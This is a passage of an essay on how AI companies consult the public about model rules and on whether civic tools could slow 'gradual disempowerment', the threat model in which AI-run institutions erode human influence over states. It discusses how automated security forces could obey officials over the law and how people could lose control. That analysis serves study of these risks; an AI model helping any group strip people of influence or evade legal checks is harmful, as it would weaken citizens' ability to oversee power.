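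The organisers made other choices that affected the result. They set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. CIP also removed statements about what the product could do or who could use it. For example, one participant wanted to keep AI from people with criminal records, which a constitution cannot do.

Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

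| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

Elo scores come from people's choices between models. A gap of 22 points is small, since it means that raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution as the more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports no significant difference.

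When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model's answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to take sides more often. If so, it was probably doing what participants had asked for, since they wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics.

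The experiment could not show how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little relevance to those prompts.

Neither research model became a product. However, when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. That attribution, and the lack of any specific focus on accessibility in Anthropic's earlier constitution, are good evidence of influence. But the principle is one of dozens, and an easy one to accept. In 2026 Anthropic replaced that constitution with one that relies more on the model's judgement. The outside contributors mentioned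 in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* were experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI first sought outside teams to design the process, offering ten grants of $100,000 in May 2023 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) said that the experiments were not intended to be binding, "at least for now", and that developing better methods mattered more than the answers. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the winners produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. Others found that opinions changed from day to day and that people recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*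 (2024). OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

OpenAI published its first complete attempt at gathering public input on its models' rules in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and ranked four possible responses to each. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Researchers looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings and turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, but participants did not comment on the Spec directly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience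 and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is no more a measure of influence than the votes of Dahl's chameleon senator, since the company had written its rules before it asked. The changes are more informative, and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the main ones:

- OpenAI adopted clearer wording on political content. The Spec would allow content for a broad audience whatever the party or politician, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them.
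- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants favoured, because of the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale.
- It deferred erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, because doing this responsibly needed more research and product work.

The adopted wording mostly clarifies an existing permission. OpenAI had also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-level rules. The refusal is reasonable on its merits, because someone ranking four replies to one prompt has little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages.

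In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI deferred its decision on erotica, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate it, Fortune (2025) reported. He defended the plan after a backlash, and the company later promised an "adult mode" for early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. Many participants had wanted this change, but it is weak evidence that they influenced OpenAI, because the company already intended to move in that direction and rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI had introduced sexually explicit chatbots first.

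OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes to the Spec, but that staff from across the company approve the final version. A change may also take time to reach the models people use. The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text. OpenAI has released tests of how well its models comply, so outsiders can at least check the models' behaviour against the Spec.

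### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums are closer to citizens' assemblies. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and polling firms recruit a representative sample from each country. Participants read briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10 on a platform with an AI moderator, question experts, and answer the same survey before and after. Meta chooses topics it considers significant, difficult and open to several solutions.

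| Forum | Participants | Changes that Meta credits to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment in the metaverse, 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | "Mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in 4 countries | User notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 887 in 5 countries | None named |
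| AI agents, 2025 | 503 in 2 countries | None named |

Meta says that the 2023 forum affected products in public use, but it is hard to tell how much. According to Meta, the forum "informed" its strategy on memory and helped a team decide on the neutral default. Participants had overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations to give a better experience, provided that users knew about it, but a company that sells personalised services would probably have built this feature anyway. The forum is more likely to have influenced the neutral default, although Meta has not published what the team would otherwise have chosen.

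Before the 2023 forum, a majority in each country thought that AI had had a positive impact, and Broxmeyer (2024) reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that this view became more common after deliberation. Participants may simply have learned more about the technology, but a forum that makes them more favourable to the host's product is useful to the host whether or not it changes the product.

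After the 2024 forum, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, and that the lab would call past participants to tell them about Meta's response (*Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists participants' views but no decision that followed. It presents their support for personalised AI as broadly supporting Meta's own vision.

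Participants consistently wanted transparency and control over their data. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements shown to them. It told users about the change, offered settings to limit some advertisements and excluded sensitive topics such as health and religion from advertising (Meta (2025)). But users could not opt out, according to MacRumors (2025). This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, because agreeing that a chatbot may remember conversations to give better answers is different from agreeing that those conversations may be used for advertising. But it suggests that Meta interpreted "control" narrowly when revenue was at stake.

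The 2025 forum involved Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants in the United States and India supported AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) for low-risk tasks, and were more open to medical or financial uses if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names no product that any of the six companies changed as a result. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Stanford planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

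### Questions the companies did not ask

Almost all of the questions put to the public were about how a model should behave once it exists, including its tone, its memory, its treatment of politics and sex, and when it should ask for permission. OpenAI's grant teams could also ask whether an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support. The companies did not ask whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it, how fast to proceed or who should own the gains.

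In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI justified this limit on the practical ground that it could test different model behaviours against each other. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also address economic impact and the distribution of benefits. OpenAI said in the same announcement that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the grants did not cover those decisions. Participants in California's state consultation went further in one respect by asking for AI companies to be liable for harm.

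Timing also narrows the agenda. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that companies are already deploying agents while people debate how much freedom to give them. A forum can still affect which of an agent's actions need approval, but deployment makes it harder to ask whether the product should exist.

The three companies compare similarly on the four questions from Arnstein's and Dahl's debates about power, but they differ somewhat in agenda control and in how they responded.

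| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2022–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controlled the agenda? | Participants could write statements, within limits set by the organisers | OpenAI chose the prompts | Meta chose the topics, with partners in 2025 |
| Was there a duty to respond? | No, but it published its data and explained its choices | No, but it gave reasons for its main refusals | No, but it promised updates |
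| What was at stake? | Rules for a research model | Wording in the Model Spec | Product features and defaults |
| Who could veto the result or end the process? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |

### The case for keeping the final say

The companies have good reasons not to let the public decide every rule. Participants cannot see some risks, as with political targeting, and OpenAI says that its survey did not ask people to weigh erotica against children's safety. Training models to follow the public's rules is also difficult. Anthropic's first attempts in 2023 produced models that answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses, and the researchers doubted that they could have succeeded without the method's developers. A thousand survey participants also have no mandate from the hundreds of millions of people who use these products. OpenAI says that its efforts complement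 government regulation and do not replace it.

Critics call such exercises "participation washing", meaning that an organisation consults people mainly to look democratic. OpenAI listed this among the dangers its grant applicants should address. The charge fits Meta's later forums best, because the company publicised the findings without naming any resulting decision. It is less convincing for Anthropic, which published its data and its doubts about its own choices, and then adopted a new principle. OpenAI falls between the two. It disclosed that it had refused popular proposals, which a company interested only in appearances might have hidden, but the change it adopted required little sacrifice.

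Safety and expertise justify a company's veto over dangerous or unworkable rules, but they do not explain why the company should choose all the questions the public is asked. They are even weaker reasons not to ask about release dates. Delaying a powerful model at the public's request would give researchers more time to test it, though the company could reply that a less careful competitor would release one first.

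A company could also give up some power while keeping its veto. At level 2 of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, for example, OpenAI could have vetoed tailored political content through a procedure fixed in advance, but any proposal it did not amend or veto would have taken effect. This would matter most for issues such as accessibility or a chatbot's default tone, where a company would rarely have a safety reason to overrule its users.

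## Whether civic tools could slow gradual disempowerment

A government that ignores a citizens' panel still needs people to pay taxes, do useful work and obey the law, and an AI company that ignores its users' advice still needs customers. These needs give the public some influence even where no formal process does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove much of this influence without anyone abolishing elections or seizing power. If the paper is right, civic tools would have to make up for influence that people are losing elsewhere, as well as inform governments.

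### Why governments respond to people

Elections are part of the reason. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a limit on what a government can do, since one that pursues goals the people reject will not stay in power. The other part is that states depend on their people. Most are funded by taxes on people's work and spending. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will follow orders, officials who will carry out policies, and a public that mostly complies without force.

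Suppose a government wants to halve pensions. Today it has to consider whether teachers and train drivers will strike, and whether the police will break up a protest that includes their own parents. If AI systems taught the lessons, drove the trains and guarded the streets, and taxes on AI companies paid for it all, pensioners would still have the same votes, but the government would no longer have to worry about strikes or police refusing orders.

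Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. Each office that replaces people with a cheaper and more reliable system may be making a sensible choice, and those that refuse may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible end point at which "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". It counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

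Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another, so elections might not be enough to keep a government responsive. For example, companies that earn more from automation can spend more on lobbying for it, and voters may get most of their political information from AI systems that those companies run. The argument depends on whether governments listen to people less when they need them less, and the closest precedent is states funded mainly by oil.

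### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use such states as an example of what happens when a government does not depend on its people for revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens (small chunks of text) that AI models process, makes the same comparison. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

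This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries that have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services. They illustrate a different danger, that a government can look after people fairly well while giving them little say in how it does so.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this lack of say. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries without oil. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce people's demands for accountability, and that oil money also pays for security forces. But many oil exporters are in the Middle East and might have been authoritarian anyway. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer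 periods, and found that oil and minerals do not generally promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept far more of the profits.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of oil depends on who collects the money rather than on the oil itself. The institutions a country had before it found oil also seem to matter. Norway was already a stable democracy and has remained one, which is encouraging for other established democracies that may soon rely partly on AI revenue.

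However, Norway and every other oil state still need their people's work. Saudi Arabia can hire foreigners to do much of it, but it still needs human soldiers and officials. AI could replace them as well, so the oil comparison may understate the danger. The comparison may also be wrong about who gains influence, because oil usually belongs to the state, whereas AI revenue would come from companies that could threaten to move or withhold their services. A government might then listen closely to the handful of firms that pay most of its taxes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that something similar has already happened, because the people with the most political influence are often not paying their fair share of tax.

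The oil debate also bears on the usual proposal for dealing with mass unemployment, which is to tax AI and share out the proceeds. This would address poverty, but the state would still depend on rent, and people who rely on its payments would have more to lose by opposing it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could give the state this leverage over its citizens. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. By the same reasoning, people would need to secure some control over the money before then.

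### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as onlookers. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and political backlash. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the people AI displaces are now often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers.

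Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while China's government can control how companies deploy AI. Fear of advanced AI could also provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth, but resistance can fail. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI may reduce that need. Kulveit and colleagues also expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to be able to hold off a revolution. The brakes Jedlička describes should therefore work best early on, while resistance can still harm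 the authority.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, agrees that governments may neglect people whose work has no economic value. But he thinks power would pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, he sees little reason why these people would lose control too. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

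This matters a great deal for research priorities, but less for someone taking part in a city's participatory budget, who loses influence either way. Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with these problems as they emerge matters more here. A slow change gives people more time to understand it, and they could use AI to help them respond. But the extra time is useful only if somebody notices the loss while the public can still act. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts the main argument and says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good proposed solution.

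### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests and could keep up with automated institutions. A delegate could read every consultation that affects its user, object to a harmful clause and explain what a new law would do. Davidson thinks giving everyone a delegate could fix many of the problems with overseeing the state.

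Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, arguing that most of the concern would disappear if everyone had a capable and loyal AI representative early enough. People could invest as well as anyone else, and their representatives would warn them when voters were about to lose control of a democracy. He would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that firms could compete to build the most loyal representative. He acknowledges that good representatives may arrive after much of the disempowerment has happened.

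Commenters on the post doubt that a representative could do much for somebody with no savings whose work nobody needs, since the representative would have nothing to bargain with. They also worry about who would run the system, because a government could reasonably require every representative to put the law first, then rewrite the law to suit itself. Another commenter replies that the powerful are split into rival groups, and that groups with good AI of their own might protect the system from one another.

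*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) points out that companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Today both sides of a lawsuit rely on human brains, so an individual can sometimes outwit a large company. A cheap personal assistant would have less chance against a system with thousands of times the computing power. A company can also design its AIs to work together, while personal delegates serve people who want different things. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the original paper with Kulveit, says that even fully aligned delegates might not solve such collective action problems in people's favour.

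Kulveit still thinks delegates would help somewhat, but thinks people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. A delegate can make better use of the power its user has, including a vote, but cannot give the user power they lack.

### Carrying preferences and holding leverage

The same distinction applies to civic tools. Most of them carry people's preferences to an authority. Some arrangements also give people something that the authority cannot do without or cannot override, such as money it needs or a vote it must obey. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Assume that the authority would never do what residents want unless it heard from them. Then:

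influence = P(authority learns what residents want) × P(authority acts on it, once it knows)

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Situation | Chance that it learns | Chance that it then acts | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The authority needs residents and has poor tools | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The authority needs residents and has perfect tools | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The authority no longer needs residents and has perfect tools | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

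While the authority needs residents, perfect tools double their influence. Once it no longer needs them, residents have less influence than they had with poor tools. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect consultation to lose influence as governments come to depend less on the people they consult, though they also call for faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes.

They also doubt that direct democracy would be enough. An authority will almost certainly act on the result of a binding referendum, but the result covers only the question on the ballot. Voters might decide ten questions a year while automated agencies make millions of smaller decisions. Voters would also be relying on AI to explain the questions.

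### Who could repeal each safeguard

To last, leverage has to survive a government that wants to remove it. Its possible sources differ in who could remove or weaken them.

| Source of leverage | What people would hold | Who could remove or weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed share of the budget | Money to allocate as they choose | Whoever can amend the rule, from a mayor to a constitutional majority |
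| Automatic referendums | A vote that needs no official's permission | Whoever sets the trigger, the wording and the threshold |
| A public veto | The power to stop a decision | The legislature, unless the constitution protects the veto |
| An enforceable duty to respond | Reasons that a court can demand | The legislature that imposed the duty |
| Public control of the tool | The software and a record of what people said | Whoever pays for it or supplies its AI model |

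Residents' control over a share of the budget is only as secure as the rule behind it. Porto Alegre, for example, suspended its participatory budget. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems, so that only a supermajority could change them. The same protection could cover money that residents allocate, but a minority of legislators could then keep a wasteful programme going. A government could also get around the rule by moving its spending to companies or agencies outside the protected budget. New York's experience since 2018 suggests that even a measure approved by voters achieves little if nobody enforces it.

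Some referendum requirements can be removed only by a referendum. An Irish government, for example, would have to win a referendum before it could change the constitution without one. But governments can still control the timing, the text or, as in British Columbia, the threshold for passing.

A veto is harder to ignore than advice. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures are enough to force a national vote on a new federal law. Such a power could stop a government from handing its police over to autonomous systems if that required a new law. But much of the change that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not require one. It could happen through thousands of separate decisions to buy software and not replace staff who leave, none of which would go to a public vote. A law could require a vote before any agency falls below a minimum number of human decision-makers, but somebody would have to set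 the minimum and check agencies against it.

The duty to respond in Belgium's German-speaking Community rests on a decree that the Community's own parliament passed and has already revised once. Such a duty would need a penalty to give people lasting leverage. For example, a court could suspend a decision until the authority had answered the public's objections. The authority could still reject the objections, but it could no longer save time by ignoring them.

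If residents run the platform, officials cannot delete an inconvenient result or quietly change how the software groups comments. Audrey Tang's principles for civic AI include treating AI as a shared good "of, by, and for" communities, according to the University of Oxford's *Civic AI*. However, most communities would have to rent the underlying model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs. A community could reduce this dependence by running models on its own computers. Even then, officials could ignore the results.

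All of these safeguards except control of the tool depend on judges, officials and police to enforce them. Today, if a minister defies a court, civil servants may refuse to carry out illegal orders. If AI systems carry out the orders instead, this protection depends on whether they follow the law or the minister. People can also keep a formal right after losing the power to use it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say over how to spend them, though kings lost that say through war and revolution as well as gradual change.

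Legal safeguards are therefore easier to win, and more likely to hold, while governments still need people. *Intelligence Curse* proposes keeping people economically relevant to extend that period, and also strengthening democratic institutions. Greenblatt doubts that tools to make people more productive would extend the period much, because they would also speed up AI development.

### Using the tools to organise in time

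Civic tools may be most useful for helping people learn about one another. Suppose that 5,000 workers would each join a strike if they expected at least 1,000 others to do so. A minister might learn from a confidential survey that all 5,000 are willing, but the workers would still not know, and each might stay at work. Publishing the results of the same survey would give the workers leverage, because the strike could then go ahead.

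Tang makes a similar case. Tang says that Taiwan's deliberation on online scams produced "common knowledge" as well as common ground, meaning that people knew what others thought and knew that the others knew it too. The participants' recommendations were concrete enough to enforce. According to Tang, 85% of participants endorsed the main package and the rest said they could live with it. Tang also reports that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year.

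Tang credits this fall to giving people a voice rather than to a better filter. A public agreement may have made it harder for platforms to resist new rules, but almost nobody defends fraud, and the government had strong reasons to act anyway. The case shows that a state can act quickly on public input when it wants to restrain companies, but it is much weaker evidence that the public could restrain the state.

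In an interview with a Japanese broadcaster (*2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*), Tang (2026) argued that the real question is whether society's ability to check for damage can keep pace with AI. Tang would let safe uses such as translation speed up, and move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. Civic tools could help with the checking. When a benefits system rejects valid claims, people notice before any national statistic records it, and a tool that connects their reports could reveal the pattern within days.

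Sahoo, however, wants some important decisions to require human deliberation even if it is slow, because people lose the ability to govern if they never practise. This seems to conflict with Kulveit and colleagues' call for faster processes, but the two proposals could apply to different decisions. People need to be able to halt a harmful system quickly, but they should take as long as they need to understand a decision to permanently give up human control of something.

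Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It would address the pace of development, which companies have left out of their own consultations. Because the assembly would be independent, its members would control the agenda, but no government would have promised to carry out their decision. The assembly's power would therefore depend on how many people were willing to vote, strike or change products in support of that decision.

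### How the tools could make the loss easier to accept

The same tools could help an unresponsive government avoid protests. Indonesian villagers were happier with projects even though their votes had hardly changed them, and groups in Google DeepMind's charity experiment liked AI facilitators that did not increase agreement. People who feel heard may be less likely to protest. Jedlička expects protest to be one of the main forces that slow disempowerment, so a successful consultation could weaken a more effective check than the consultation itself.

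Trust in government can rise without citizens gaining any influence, though supporters of civic tools often present rising trust as a success in itself. Graham, in *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, credits Tang with pushing trust in Taiwan's government from single digits to 70%. Some of that trust may be a fair response to better government, and a change of ruling party and other events in those years could also have contributed.

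Accurate information about public opinion also helps an authority that wants to concede as little as possible. Suppose 30% of residents oppose an automated benefits system, and a tool shows that two-thirds of them would be satisfied with a telephone helpline. The authority can set up the helpline, reduce the opposition to 10% and keep the system. This may be a good compromise, since the residents get something they wanted. But if it happens with each new system, residents may win a concession every time and still have no say over any of the systems.

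*Algorithmic A-Legality* is even more pessimistic. It points out that countries with free elections and a free press have great inequalities of power and wealth, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain AI companies and the systems they build. This goes too far, because inequality in democracies shows that voters have weak control, not that they have none, and inequality might be much worse without elections.

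Participation does not always pacify people. In Chengdu, residents who took part in local budgeting saw slightly more need for the central government to improve, even as they grew more satisfied with its policies. A tool may calm people or encourage them to demand more, depending on whether it shows them what happened to their demands. A platform that displays every refused request, rather than only thanking residents for their comments, gives them something to organise around.

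Sahoo estimates how long procedural safeguards might delay gradual disempowerment. In his simulation, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and some resources are reserved for high-impact problems. The figures come from equations that assume this capacity erodes as institutions delegate more, so they are not evidence about how fast it would happen. The reasoning behind them is more useful. A right to contest decisions needs people with the skill and time to use it, and both may become scarce if AI does most of the analysis. This already matters in São Paulo, where the better organised residents' councils filed most of the appeals.

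### Measuring whether influence is falling

Kulveit and colleagues call for measuring how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. If a city recorded what it planned to do before each consultation and what it decided afterwards, residents could see over the years whether their input was changing fewer decisions, even as more people took part.

Appeals are another indicator. If the share of refusals that São Paulo's officials revise on appeal fell from 18% to 2% over the next decade, the officials might be listening less, or they might be making fewer mistakes. An independent panel could reassess a random sample of the refusals each year to find out which. If the panel still thought that about 18% were wrong, the fall would suggest that the right to appeal was losing its effect.

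Such records would have to cover important decisions as well as small ones. Otherwise, a government could follow residents' wishes on every playground, ignore them on automated policing, and still score well on average. It would be unwise to let the government do the measuring, because it could raise its score by consulting only on decisions it had not yet thought about. An audit office or a university could measure a random sample of decisions instead, but it would need a legal right to see the government's plans before the government consulted the public.
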